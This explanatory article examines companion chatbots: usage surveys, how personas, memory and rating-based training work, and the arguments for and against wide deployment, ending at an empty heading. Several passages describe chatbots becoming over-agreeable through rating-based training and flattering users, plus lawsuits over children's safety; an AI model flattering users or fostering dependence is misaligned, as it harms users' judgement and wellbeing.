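# Companion chatbots: the case for and against their wide deployment

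## What companion chatbots are and how many people use them

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that people use for ongoing friendship, romance, comfort or casual conversation. Some companies sell chatbots specifically for companionship, but people also use general-purpose chatbots this way. People disagree about whether companion chatbots should be widely available. Supporters point to relief from loneliness, opponents point to dependence and several deaths, and a third group would allow them under rules about age, design and how they handle crises.

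### Companion apps and general-purpose assistants

Companion apps are built and marketed for companionship or character chat. Replika gives each user one persistent friend or partner. Character.AI offers a huge catalogue of characters, many of them written by other users and based on fiction or celebrities. People use general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, for drafting, searching, programming and much else, and some also confide in them.

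Far more people use general-purpose assistants than companion apps. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,000 Americans who had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. In the previous six months, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI. Only 1% named Character.AI as the chatbot they used most. These figures cover use of any kind, so they don't prove that people used ChatGPT for those purposes, but the gap is so large that a good deal of such use must have been on ChatGPT. Newsday, reporting on the survey, described people sharing private thoughts and feelings with assistants that companies market mainly as productivity tools.

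Some users also make general-purpose assistants more like companion apps. In the same survey, 28% had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them, 19% had named it and 16% had chosen personality traits for it. A general-purpose assistant that has a name and a personality and remembers past conversations differs from a companion app mostly in its marketing.

### How a companion chatbot works

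A companion chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. The model writes a reply one piece at a time, adding each piece to the text before predicting the next. Developers train it further on example conversations so that it answers a message instead of continuing it.

A companion chatbot's character comes from a persona, which is ordinary text that the software places before the conversation. On Character.AI, a character's creator writes a greeting and a description from the character's point of view, and can add sample dialogue. Because the model continues the whole text, describing a ship's doctor as sardonic makes sardonic replies more likely. The model itself stays the same, so one model can supply thousands of characters at once.

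A language model on its own retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so memory also has to be added. The software around the model saves old messages, or short notes such as "has a job interview on Tuesday", and inserts the ones that look relevant into the text that goes to the model. A user who writes on Tuesday evening that the day went badly may then get a reply about the interview. If the software fails to retrieve the note, the character appears to have forgotten. If the company replaces the model, the character's manner can change overnight, even though the persona and the notes are the same.

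Character.AI lets users rate a reply from one to four stars, and other products have thumbs up and down. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use such ratings to train a second model that predicts how well people will rate a reply. They then adjust the language model to produce replies with higher predicted ratings. This makes the replies more pleasant, but it can also make them too agreeable, because people tend to rate agreement highly and a rating given seconds after a reply doesn't measure how the user is doing a month later.

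### A short history

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that picked out keywords and turned a user's statements back into questions, as a psychotherapist might. Weizenbaum was disturbed by how readily people confided in a program that understood nothing they typed. Replika launched in November 2017. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had earlier built a chatbot from the text messages of a friend who had died. Character.AI, created by the former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, opened to the public in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT. After several lawsuits accused the company of endangering children, it announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). A year later it filed for bankruptcy protection.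 According to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, the company is still operating while it looks for a buyer, and Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property.

### How many people use them

Companies' own user counts tend to be high. Replika's passed 40 million in 2025, but that cumulative count includes people who tried the app once and left. Monthly figures are more useful. In a lawsuit against Character.AI, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) put its monthly active users at over 20 million. Neither figure separates people who come for company from those who come to play a text adventure.

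The two main American surveys of why people use chatbots appear to contradict each other. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and 49% said they ever use an AI chatbot. Of those users, 8% said they ever use one "for companionship" and 20% "for emotional support or advice", which is 4% and 10% of all adults. Four per cent of US adults is more than ten million people. Men and women were equally likely to report companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice.

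Three months later, researchers at Elon University in North Carolina reported that 27% of adult internet users "have significant emotional or social interactions" with language models (Elon University, 2026). The survey's definition was much looser than that. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the full report on the survey by Rainie and Husser, people qualified if they used a language model at least occasionally and had used one in the past six months for any of seven purposes: sharing thoughts and experiences, getting advice on personal matters, companionship when lonely, discussing feelings, roleplay, romantic chat and, at the top of the list, "to amuse or entertain themselves". An occasional user who had turned to a language model for entertainment even once in that period therefore counted as an AI companion user.

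Two-thirds of the people who qualified had selected entertainment as a purpose. Multiplying each purpose's share by 27% converts it to a share of all adult internet users, which removes most of the disagreement with Pew Research Center's figures. Pew's entertainment figure comes from *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), a table of every use in the February survey.

| Purpose | Gottfried and colleagues, share of all US adults | Rainie and Husser, share of adult internet users |
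|---|---|---|
| Fun or entertainment | 25% | about 18% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% | about 10% (advice on personal matters); about 9% (discussing feelings) |
| Companionship | 4% | about 5% (companionship when lonely) |
| Romantic chat | not asked | about 2% |
| Any of Elon's seven purposes | not asked | 27% |

Pew would have reported a figure close to Elon's 27% if it had used Elon's definition, because entertainment alone would have brought in 25% of adults. A better estimate of how many American adults use chatbots for company in the ordinary sense is 4% to 5%, with about 10% using them for personal advice or support. Elon's figure is a fair count of people who use chatbots for something other than work and facts, but it doesn't reliably show how many have a companion. In that group, 45% called AI just a tool, like a search engine or a calculator.

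Wording affects the results even within one questionnaire. Of the 1,000 people in the Elon group, all surveyed in the same week, 20% ticked companionship when lonely as a way they had used AI, while 38% agreed with the statement "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone". When asked to describe their relationship with AI, 17% chose the option that it had become somewhat like a friend or confidant. When asked directly whether they considered AI a friend, 31% said yes and another 15% said it was more complicated than that. Agree-or-disagree statements are known to draw extra agreement because agreeing takes less effort than objecting, and people use the word "friend" loosely. The word "companionship" may lower the figure if people who chat with a machine every night are reluctant to call it that.

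The samples differ too. Pew recruits its panel mainly by drawing home addresses at random and includes people who are rarely online. For Elon, the polling firm YouGov interviewed internet users from its online panels and weighted them to resemble the population. Such panels may still overrepresent keen users of technology after weighting. One possible sign of this is that *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), another Elon survey from the same month, found that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week, while Pew found that 49% *ever* use a chatbot. Growth over the three months between the surveys is unlikely to explain that gap.

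Estimates of romantic use are even less precise. Gizmodo cites a survey by Match.com and the Kinsey Institute in which 16% of adults had interacted with AI as a romantic companion, about seven times the share that the Elon data imply for romantic chat. "Interacted with" can include people who tried it once out of curiosity. In a British survey, 33% of respondents had used AI for company or support at least once in a year. Figures like these should be reported with the survey question.

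### How researchers measure loneliness and well-being

Loneliness is the distressing feeling of having less human connection, or poorer connection, than one wants. It differs from being alone, since a student in a crowded dormitory may still be lonely. Because it is a feeling, researchers measure it by asking people questions. The best-known questionnaire, the UCLA Loneliness Scale, has 20 questions, such as how often a person feels left out or lacks companionship. Each answer scores from 1 to 4, for a total between 20 and 80. A three-question version suits large surveys. Most of the questions avoid the word "lonely", which some people are ashamed to apply to themselves. Some experiments instead ask people to rate how lonely they feel right now. This single rating captures a passing mood well but lasting loneliness poorly, so scores on one measure can fall without falling on the other.

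Well-being is harder to define. Some researchers ask how satisfied people are with their lives overall, some ask how often they felt cheerful or calm over the past two weeks, and others use symptoms of depression or anxiety as a proxy. Two studies of well-being may therefore have measured quite different things.

To compare results across all these scales, researchers convert them into standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation is the usual spread of scores in a group. Suppose loneliness scores average 40 with an SD of 10. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall between 30 and 50. The size of an effect is then:

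effect in SD = (average with the chatbot − average without it) ÷ SD

If people given a chatbot average 38 and people without one average 40, the effect is −0.2 SD. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. An effect of −0.2 SD would move a person from the middle of the group to a position where about 42% of people are less lonely and 58% are lonelier. The same average could occur if everybody improved slightly, or if a few people improved a lot while others got worse.

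### Why a link between use and loneliness can run either way

People who use chatbots for company are often lonelier than people who don't. Gallup found this among people aged 15 to 22, but its researchers said their data could not show whether one causes the other, as Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, or chatbot use may make people lonelier, for instance by taking up evenings they would have spent with friends. Something else, such as illness or a move to a new city, could also cause both. All three explanations are consistent with the Elon survey, in which 29% of the least sociable respondents had used AI for companionship when lonely, compared with 15% of the most sociable.

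A correlation between chatbot use and loneliness can conceal a benefit. For example, people who take up a chatbot might fall from 50 to 46 on a loneliness scale, while people who never felt the need for one stay at 40. A survey taken at the end would find users 6 points lonelier than non-users, even though the chatbot had helped every user.

Longitudinal studies give better evidence of cause and effect because they measure the same people several times. If loneliness in January predicts chatbot use in June, but use in January does not predict loneliness in June, it is more likely that loneliness leads to chatbot use than the reverse. But other events between the measurements can affect both. Someone who loses a job in March may be lonelier and online more often by June, and the researchers may never learn about the job.

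A randomised trial deals with this by choosing at random who gets the chatbot. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so a later difference too large to be chance comes from what the researchers assigned. But trials are less realistic than ordinary use. They last days or weeks, while some people keep up these relationships for years, and people assigned to chat with a machine differ from those who sought one out. The result also depends on the comparison, since a chatbot may do better than sitting alone but worse than a phone call to a friend.

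Randomisation supports causal conclusions only about what the researchers assigned. If they assign people to a chatbot but let them decide how long to talk, a finding that the heaviest users ended up loneliest is only a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial, and any of the explanations above could account for it.

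## The case for making them widely available

Few supporters of companion chatbots have set out their case as a formal argument. Replika's founder, the head of Meta, some psychologists and many users have each defended parts of it, and the parts fit together roughly like this:

1. Loneliness is common and does serious harm.
2. Nobody can supply human company on demand to everyone who lacks it.
3. Chatbots are cheap and always available, and many people feel less judged by them than by other people.
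4. For many users, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is nobody.
5. Talking to a chatbot is better for these users than having nobody to talk to.
6. Adults are entitled to choose their own company.

Therefore, companies should be free to offer companion chatbots widely to adults.

Supporters often leave the fifth premise unstated, but the first four prove little without it. A cheap, tireless product that left lonely people lonelier would not help them, even if they had nobody else. The premise about choice could justify wide availability on its own. Most people think adults should be free to spend their evenings watching television whether or not it is good for them, and the same could apply to talking to a chatbot.

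### Loneliness and the shortage of human company

About one in six people worldwide is lonely, according to *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025), the World Health Organization (WHO) news release for a global report by its Commission on Social Connection. The rate is 17–21% among people aged 13 to 29, and teenagers are the loneliest. About 24% of people in low-income countries report loneliness, compared with about 11% in high-income countries. WHO also links loneliness to more than 871,000 deaths a year.

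The death figure is much less certain than the others. Researchers can't observe a death from loneliness, so they compare how often lonely people and other people die. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people who aren't lonely die in a given year, compared with 11 in every 1,000 lonely people. An estimate of this kind attributes the extra death to loneliness. But illness can make people both lonelier and more likely to die, and WHO itself lists poor health among the causes of loneliness. Adjusting for illness reduces this problem but rarely eliminates it. The case for chatbots doesn't depend on the death toll, because loneliness is painful by definition and affects a sixth of humanity.

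WHO's work doesn't directly support the rest of the argument. WHO attributes higher risks of stroke, heart disease and early death to loneliness and social isolation (an actual lack of contact) together. A chatbot might ease the loneliness, but someone who talks only to a chatbot is as isolated as before, so the relief might not bring the health benefits of having friends. WHO's release doesn't include chatbots among its remedies, which include parks, libraries, cafés, psychological treatment and putting one's phone away during conversations.

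Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made the best-known statement about the shortage of company on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, when he said that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants "something like 15". He gave no source, and the figure of fewer than three is probably too low. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025) cites a 2021 report in which nearly half of Americans said they had three or fewer friends, which would mean that more than half had at least four. The correction doesn't undermine his broader point that many people want more connection than they have. He doubted that chatbots would replace meeting in person, which he called better in many ways "when you can have" it.

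Governments can pay for a library or a therapist, but a friendship needs another person who has the time and wants to be there. Americans seem to have less of that time than they used to. AI Frontiers cites University of Rochester research that found average time with friends fell from an hour a day in 2003 to 20 minutes in 2020, although the pandemic must explain part of the drop. Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025) pointed out that not everyone can afford psychotherapy or has loving friends and family to confide in.

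Even *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* grants in its abstract that asking people for empathy is often an imposition, and that they often respond with unwelcome advice.

### The founders' claims and their interests

Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder, has made one of the fullest cases for making companion chatbots widely available. In a podcast interview, Pioneers of AI's *Replika is building your next friend*, she said that after she built a chatbot from her dead friend's messages, people who had never met him began confiding in it. She took this as a sign of how badly people need someone to hear them, and set out to build a friend who would be available "24/7 to talk about anything that's on your mind".

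Kuyda also rejects the charge that companion apps caused the loneliness they claim to treat. "We were already there before," she told Rödder in an interview for *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* in October 2025. WHO's dates support her. *From loneliness to social connection* (2025), WHO's plain-language summary of the commission's report, gives the period as 2014 to 2023 for the one-in-six figure and 2014 to 2019 for the death estimate. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. These dates rule out chatbots as the cause of most of the loneliness WHO counted, but they don't show that chatbots reduce it.

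Both founders had a product to promote. Kuyda was running Replika when she spoke to Pioneers of AI, and she remained an adviser after stepping down as chief executive in early 2025. Replika sells subscriptions, and Rödder noted that users who want an intimate relationship have to pay for it. Zuckerberg was speaking as Meta launched a standalone app for its assistant. Their claims may still be true, but they need support from people with less to gain.

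Some academics have made this case, with reservations. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, proposed that expressions of empathy from AI could improve human welfare, partly because AI can simulate empathy without the same biases that people have, such as the tendency to feel more for those who resemble them. The article also acknowledged "serious pitfalls". One of its authors, the psychologist Paul Bloom, later made a narrower case in The New Yorker's *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem*. Bloom argued that loneliness, like pain, normally prompts people to do something about it. Some people, especially the elderly and the cognitively impaired, suffer without being able to act on that signal, and Bloom thinks it humane to offer them a chatbot. Bloom is more worried about everyone else. Pereira (2025), in *In the News*, a University of Toronto summary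 of the essay, described Bloom's concern that relieving loneliness could undermine essential parts of what makes people human.

### What users say

Users' own accounts are the most direct evidence that some people turn to chatbots because they have nobody else. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Some had used companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, and others had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The interviews lasted 66 minutes on average, and twelve participants then reviewed their old chats and annotated screenshots of important moments.

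Many of these users had started talking to a chatbot when they were lonely. One 18-year-old said he had needed to talk to someone, "but no one was there". A student with no family or friends nearby found it hard to connect with her peers because of her ethnicity. A man with an emotionally abusive mother felt unable to tell his friends about his family troubles.

They stayed partly because the chatbot was easy to talk to. One woman, whose friends were busy and lived in other cities, liked not having to wait anxiously for a reply. Several said they could now talk about their problems without burdening anyone. One man's girlfriend had told a friend his secrets, which then spread through his whole circle. He felt safer telling a chatbot. He reasoned that his friends would make a fuss if they learned he snored, but a big company wouldn't care.

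Most participants thought the relationship had done them good overall. One man used his chatbot to recover from autistic meltdowns between therapy appointments, and said it took about 20 minutes. A woman with depression and anxiety said she now took her medication more reliably. Another participant considered it a success that he had given up both his medication and his therapy. Chen and Hiniker were less comfortable with that, since patients and therapists should usually decide together when to stop. He may well have felt better, but an interview can't show how he would have done with continued treatment.

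The chatbots were also less dependable than the phrase "always available" suggests. One woman opened her app and found part of a long conversation missing, and later learned that the company might never restore it. Abrupt model changes caused a similar problem at Replika. Kuyda told Pioneers of AI that users felt they had lost their partner, and the company began letting people go back to older versions.

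### What interviews cannot show

Chen and Hiniker recruited through Reddit, the Chinese platform RedNote and Discord groups about companion platforms, and by contacting people who had already spoken publicly about their relationships. These methods are unlikely to reach people who tried a chatbot for a week and got bored, and people who feel deeply ashamed may not volunteer. The sample also had only 16 people, four of whom suggested that their companion might someday join them outside the digital world. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 52%.

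Timing is another problem, because people tend to look for comfort when they feel worst, and many would then improve whatever they did. One participant took up a chatbot during exams and felt much less need for it afterward. Another started after a breakup and deleted the app about two months later, once she was seeing more of her friends. Both might credit the chatbot with a recovery that would have happened anyway. Chen and Hiniker say that their findings are about participants' perceptions and don't establish cause and effect.

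A larger interview study suggests that the benefits depend on the user. For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language community devoted to romance with AI, recording over 62 hours of conversation. They concluded that a chatbot tends to intensify the emotional state a user already has, so the same technology helps some people and harms others. If so, a chatbot is better than nobody for some lonely people and worse for others, and an average across users would hide the difference. But Pang and colleagues interviewed only people whose relationships were continuing, so they missed anyone who had quit, whether happily or not. Chen and Hiniker included six people whose relationships had ended.

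Some users already have human company. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a boyfriend, and her chats with an AI companion left her less keen to talk to him. She called him "probably the biggest victim". Chen and Hiniker also cite a survey by Willoughby and colleagues of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, in which 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner.

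Supporters can reply that someone with plenty of friends may still have nobody to talk to at midnight. Kuyda says Replika users typically have one long session before going to sleep, when they are home alone. This defence is reasonable, but it narrows the claim. Having a chatbot to talk to while everyone else is asleep is a convenience for most people and a lifeline for a few, and the interviews can't show how many belong to each group.

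### Adults' right to choose

In his argument from choice, Zuckerberg makes the moral claim that companies and critics shouldn't be too quick to overrule what people want. He also makes the factual claim that people "know what's valuable in their lives", so that when a user values a habit that an observer thinks is bad, the user is usually right. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted this, pointing out that TikTok users might not say they're happy with the time they spend on it. Zuckerberg answered that people have a good sense of what they want.

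Some of Chen and Hiniker's participants would agree with Patel. One described her relationship as "an addiction that keeps me coming back", and another had to put her phone in a drawer so she could study. The moral claim can still hold in these cases, because a right to choose includes a right to make choices one later regrets. Bloom makes the related point that nobody will have to take up an AI friendship and plenty of people will abstain.

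Kuyda goes further and opposes legal regulation, preferring standards that the industry develops with researchers. She told Rödder that banning companion apps would make sense only after banning pornography and video games. But she thinks children shouldn't use companions until researchers understand the effects.

The argument from choice therefore doesn't cover some of the people for whom the argument from need is strongest. Teenagers have the highest rates of loneliness in WHO's figures, but Kuyda wouldn't let them use companion chatbots. People with cognitive impairments are among Bloom's clearest candidates for a chatbot, but some of them can't make an informed choice about one. The case for giving one to those people has to rest on whether it does them good.

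### Practising for human relationships

Supporters also claim that chatbots can help shy people return to human company. A shy person can rehearse a difficult conversation as often as they like without risking embarrassment, become more confident, and then try it with another person. According to Simpol's *The promise, peril of AI companionship*, Kuyda told a TED audience about a socially anxious student who built up confidence with Replika. If this works generally, it counters the worry that chatbots keep people at home, because successful users would need them less.

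Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants described something similar. One woman called her relationship with her companion "a trial run". It kept telling her that she was funnier and cleverer than she thought, and she credited this with helping her make friends when she started college. Another woman learned to say when she was upset instead of letting her anger build up. A third, who came from a family prone to lashing out, said she had learned to identify what she was feeling and to pause before acting on it.

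These stories are encouraging, but they leave a lot open. Many people make friends in their first weeks at college, with or without a chatbot. During the relationship, the same woman also stopped going on calls with her existing friends and spent her nights texting her companion instead. Chatbots also give people plenty of practice at talking about their own feelings, but hardly any reason to listen to somebody else's. The 18-year-old admitted that he hadn't really asked his companion how she felt. The woman who learned to pause before lashing out said that she now found it harder to comfort other people. One man said the relationship had left him wanting a partner who was "a little more obedient".

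Practice with a chatbot may therefore help people open up but do little to teach them patience or compromise. Chatbots that disagree and occasionally require something of the user might teach more, though many users would probably like them less.

### Which premises can be tested

Most of the argument rests on factual claims that can be tested. Researchers already measure how common loneliness is, and they can follow people for years to see how much harm it does. They could test whether human company is unavailable by offering lonely people regular visits or group activities and counting how many remain lonely. Prices and opening hours are easy to check, and surveys of ordinary users, instead of enthusiasts, could show how many feel less judged by a chatbot. To find out whether users would otherwise have nobody to talk to, researchers could ask them to keep diaries, or see what they do when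 an app goes down for an evening.

Testing whether a chatbot is better than no company requires randomised trials that compare people given a chatbot with similar people left to their usual routines. The argument that chatbots help people practise talking to others also needs a trial, one that recruits shy participants and counts, months later, how many conversations they start with other people.

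The claim that adults are entitled to choose their own company is a moral one that no experiment can establish, but researchers can test Zuckerberg's claim that users are good judges of what is valuable to them. They could pay a random half of a group of regular users to stop using companion chatbots for a month, compare the two halves, and then ask those who stopped whether they want to go back.

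## The case against

Many critics of companion chatbots accept that talking to one can make a lonely person feel better. They worry about what this relief does to people over time, and about who profits from it. Stated as premises, their case runs:

1. A chatbot gives the feeling of company without the substance, because it has no stake in the user's life.
2. Loneliness pushes people to seek company. A chatbot eases the feeling without meeting the need, so it weakens the push.
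3. Human relationships take patience and skill, and people who get used to effortless agreement will lose these or never acquire them.
4. Companies profit when users become attached, so they have little reason to send users back to other people.
5. The people most drawn to companion chatbots are the least able to bear the risks.

Therefore, companies should not offer chatbots widely as companions.

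Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who has studied people's relationships with computers since the 1970s, comes closest to accepting the whole argument. The Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn’t actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023) reported her advice to draw a hard line against AI friends. Paul Bloom has stated the claim about relief most clearly, although he would make exceptions.

### Turkle on pretend empathy

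Turkle spent years studying toys and robots that seem to want care before she turned to chatbots. They included Tamagotchis, Furbies and Paro, a robot seal for elderly people. She found that people become attached to what they look after, and readily believe that it cares for them in return.

*Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, Turkle's new preface to her 2015 book, describes a talk at her college reunion in June 2024 in which she showed ChatGPT to her former classmates. Many of them had lost partners or were ill. She told the chatbot she was finding the reunion hard, and it answered in a warm, concerned voice. She spent the rest of the talk arguing that chatbots cannot know or hear anybody. Over the following days, her classmates asked her to help them put ChatGPT on their phones.

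She calls what they heard "pretend empathy". She says empathy means putting yourself in someone's place and committing to stay with them, while a chatbot can only produce the words. In her view, it risks nothing in the conversation, and when the user leaves, it "doesn't care if you cook dinner or commit suicide". Routledge (2026) similarly argued in a Fortune commentary that people's deepest social needs are about mattering to others, and that support on demand can't meet those needs.

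Some evidence suggests that people care who wrote the words. *Against frictionless AI* (Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht, 2026) cites a study in which people rated AI-written empathic replies above human ones, but gave lower ratings once they knew that an AI had written them. But Replika's users know from the start that they are talking to an AI, and many are satisfied anyway. Turkle herself told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that many people find pretend empathy fairly satisfying.

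Even if Turkle is right about what chatbots lack, that doesn't show they do harm. A novel can also make a reader feel less alone, though its characters have no stake in the reader's life. To justify opposing wide deployment, critics need to show that chatbots make the rest of their users' lives worse.

### Loneliness as a signal

In a 2025 New Yorker essay, which Pereira quotes, Bloom wrote that loneliness can get people to contact a friend, accept an invitation or look for a date. He added that it makes them work harder at the relationships they already have, for instance by controlling their moods and taking more interest in others. Bloom thinks the discomfort shapes people in ways they don't notice, and that "we may not like what we become without it".

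Zohar and colleagues develop the idea by comparing loneliness to hunger, thirst and pain. There are two ways to stop such a signal. A meal stops hunger by supplying food, while a painkiller stops the pain of a broken ankle without healing it, so the patient may walk on it. Bloom's argument works if a chatbot is like the painkiller. Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, puts chatbots somewhere between the two. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, she says a starving person with nothing else should eat the chips, but shouldn't let them replace better food.

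Bloom makes an exception for people who can't act on the signal, such as an 85-year-old widow who has outlived her friends. He and his co-authors write that it would be "cruel" to deny chatbots to people isolated by age, disability or cognitive decline. Bloom gave Nautilus the example of an 80-year-old with dementia who gets no visitors but whose chatbot would keep talking to her for hours, however often she repeated herself.

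Bereavement is a less clear exception. A newly widowed man misses one particular person, and socialising will not bring her back. But if he is healthy and 60, loneliness may lead him to join a walking group a year later.

A small study suggests that a machine can also help older people contact others. Bennett (2026), in *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness*, describes 34 people over 50 who lived alone and were given Amazon Echo voice assistants. Their loneliness fell slightly over three months, and it fell more among those whose device had a screen for video calls. One man used his to call a niece he hadn't seen for a long time. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from contact with relatives. An Echo's ability to hold a conversation is also much more limited than a modern companion chatbot's.

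Defenders can also question how well the signal works for everyone else. If someone has been lonely for ten years, the signal evidently hasn't been enough, and a chatbot might give them enough calm or confidence to go out. Bloom's more recent view gives this reply some support. According to Big Think's *The psychology of solitude, perversion, and AI companionship*, he now argues that the United States has an epidemic of solitude rather than loneliness, and that AI companionship is speeding it up. If Americans are spending more time alone without feeling lonelier, the signal was already failing for many of them before they had chatbots.

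Bloom's exception for housebound and bereaved people is humane, but it would probably cover only a small share of users. In the Gallup survey that Gault reported, which covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if all of the remaining 7% had used AI as a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of those who had. So at least roughly four in five of the young people who used AI as a companion had a friend they could have contacted instead.

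Critics also say that chatbots make people lonelier. This could be true over time even if chatbots relieve loneliness in the short term. A user who feels less lonely after chatting each evening might call friends less often and have fewer friends to call by the end of the year. Dunn and her colleague Dunnigan Folk found a pattern consistent with this in a year-long survey, in which using chatbots for company predicted greater emotional isolation four months later. Users would then feel the urge to seek people again, but possibly after some of their friendships had lapsed.

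### Agreement and social skills

Friends disagree, need help at inconvenient times and sometimes want to talk about themselves. Zohar and colleagues call this friction, and argue that it strengthens relationships and corrects people when they are wrong. A chatbot that agrees with nearly everything doesn't correct them. Bloom told Nautilus that he worries most about the young, who in his view don't improve without pushback.

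Zohar and colleagues argue that some difficulty is good, but not all, citing research in which moderate effort made tasks more meaningful and excessive effort overwhelmed people. They say their objection doesn't apply to washing machines, because those remove only tedium, while AI also removes the difficulties people learn from. This distinction is reasonable, but their evidence for it comes mainly from studying, writing and similar work. They cite no study that followed chatbot users and found that their social skills declined.

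*Social friction vs. cognitive efficiency*, which compares asking people for help with asking AI, applies the idea of a "safety behaviour" from clinical psychology, meaning something an anxious person does to avoid a feared situation. A student afraid of criticism might take every question to a chatbot. This brings relief, but the student never discovers that criticism from a teacher is bearable, so the fear persists.

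Turkle makes the broadest version of the claim in *Artificial Intimacy*, a book published in September 2026. Cooperman (2026), in an essay of the same title about the book, retells Turkle's story of an eight-year-old in Chicago who uses the same phone to talk to ChatGPT and to his grandparents in China. He regards them as the same kind of thing, a personality he can reach by phone. Turkle predicts that children who grow up with chatbots "won't develop the capacity for human reciprocity". That prediction can't be checked until those children are adults, and one boy's confusion is weak evidence for it.

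The best evidence for the defenders comes from an experiment by Dunn and colleagues. Participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half talked to an AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. This supports the defenders' claim about practice, at least when somebody has a particular conversation in mind, but it doesn't show what happens to a person who spends two hours every night with a companion that never objects.

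Users themselves report few problems. In the Elon University survey by Rainie and Anderson, 18% of people who use language models said AI had improved their social skills and 9% said it had worsened them. But most of these users don't use chatbots mainly for company, and people are poor judges of how considerate they themselves are.

### Profit and vulnerable users

Turkle distrusts the companies' motives as well as their products. She argues that Silicon Valley makes money by keeping people at their screens, and that the industry, having weakened conversation with social media, now sells chatbots as a cure for loneliness. She sees simulated empathy as a way to keep users engaged.

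Therapists, like companies that sell companion chatbots, earn more when clients come back, so a profit motive alone doesn't establish harm. But therapists have professional duties and are supposed to end treatment when it has done its work, whereas a subscription app has no equivalent endpoint. Whether the profit motive harms users therefore depends on how companies behave when users' interests conflict with revenue.

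The claim about vulnerable users is plausible but incomplete. Dunn says researchers don't yet know whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people, and calls the question urgent. The claim is also in tension with Bloom's exception, because the people with dementia who have the most to gain from a patient chatbot may be the least able to notice when it gives bad advice.

Bloom responds that the risks should be compared. He told Nautilus that self-driving cars should be judged by whether they kill fewer people than human drivers do, not by whether they ever kill anyone. Likewise, he wants to know whether people become depressed or delusional more often after talking to a chatbot than after talking to a therapist, their mother or their best friend. This standard is fair, but applying it requires knowing how often each kind of conversation goes badly. For users who have nobody else, the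 comparison should also include talking to no one.

### Effects on people who don't use them

Turkle also worries about the effect on society as a whole. "We start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver," she told Hayes (2026) in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*. Someone used to instant, attentive replies may see a friend who answers the next day as cold. On a first date, a person who has never used a companion app could face expectations that the other person formed by using one.

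People who don't use chatbots could also lose company. If several people in a group of friends start spending their evenings with them, the rest will get fewer invitations. A family might visit a grandmother less often because her chatbot seems to keep her happy.

Effects like these would weaken the argument from choice, because a right to choose one's own company doesn't obviously include a right to make other people worse off. But people often make their friends worse off, by moving away or taking up a new hobby, and few would want the law to stop them. The effects would have to be large to justify restricting what adults do at home.

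There is very little evidence either way. Turkle's fieldwork can show how some users' expectations change, but it can't measure how widespread those changes are. *A bridge, not a destination*, a study of YouTube comments about AI therapy, found commenters who feared a repeat of social media, with chatbots helping just enough to stop people looking for something better. Their comments can't show whether this is happening.

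Ordinary randomised trials are poorly suited to detecting whether chatbots change shared norms. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness and increased time with other people. But both groups lived in a society where many people use chatbots, so any change in shared norms would have affected them equally. Researchers could look for such a change by comparing schools or towns where chatbots caught on at different times, and asking non-users there about their friendships.

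People were already speaking less before ChatGPT, so any further decline might have happened without companion chatbots. Valeria Pfeifer, a psychologist at the University of Missouri-Kansas City, analysed audio samples from more than 2,000 people in 22 studies. Between 2005 and 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year, a total decline of 28%. Pfeifer suspects that typed messages explain much of it.

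### Public opinion

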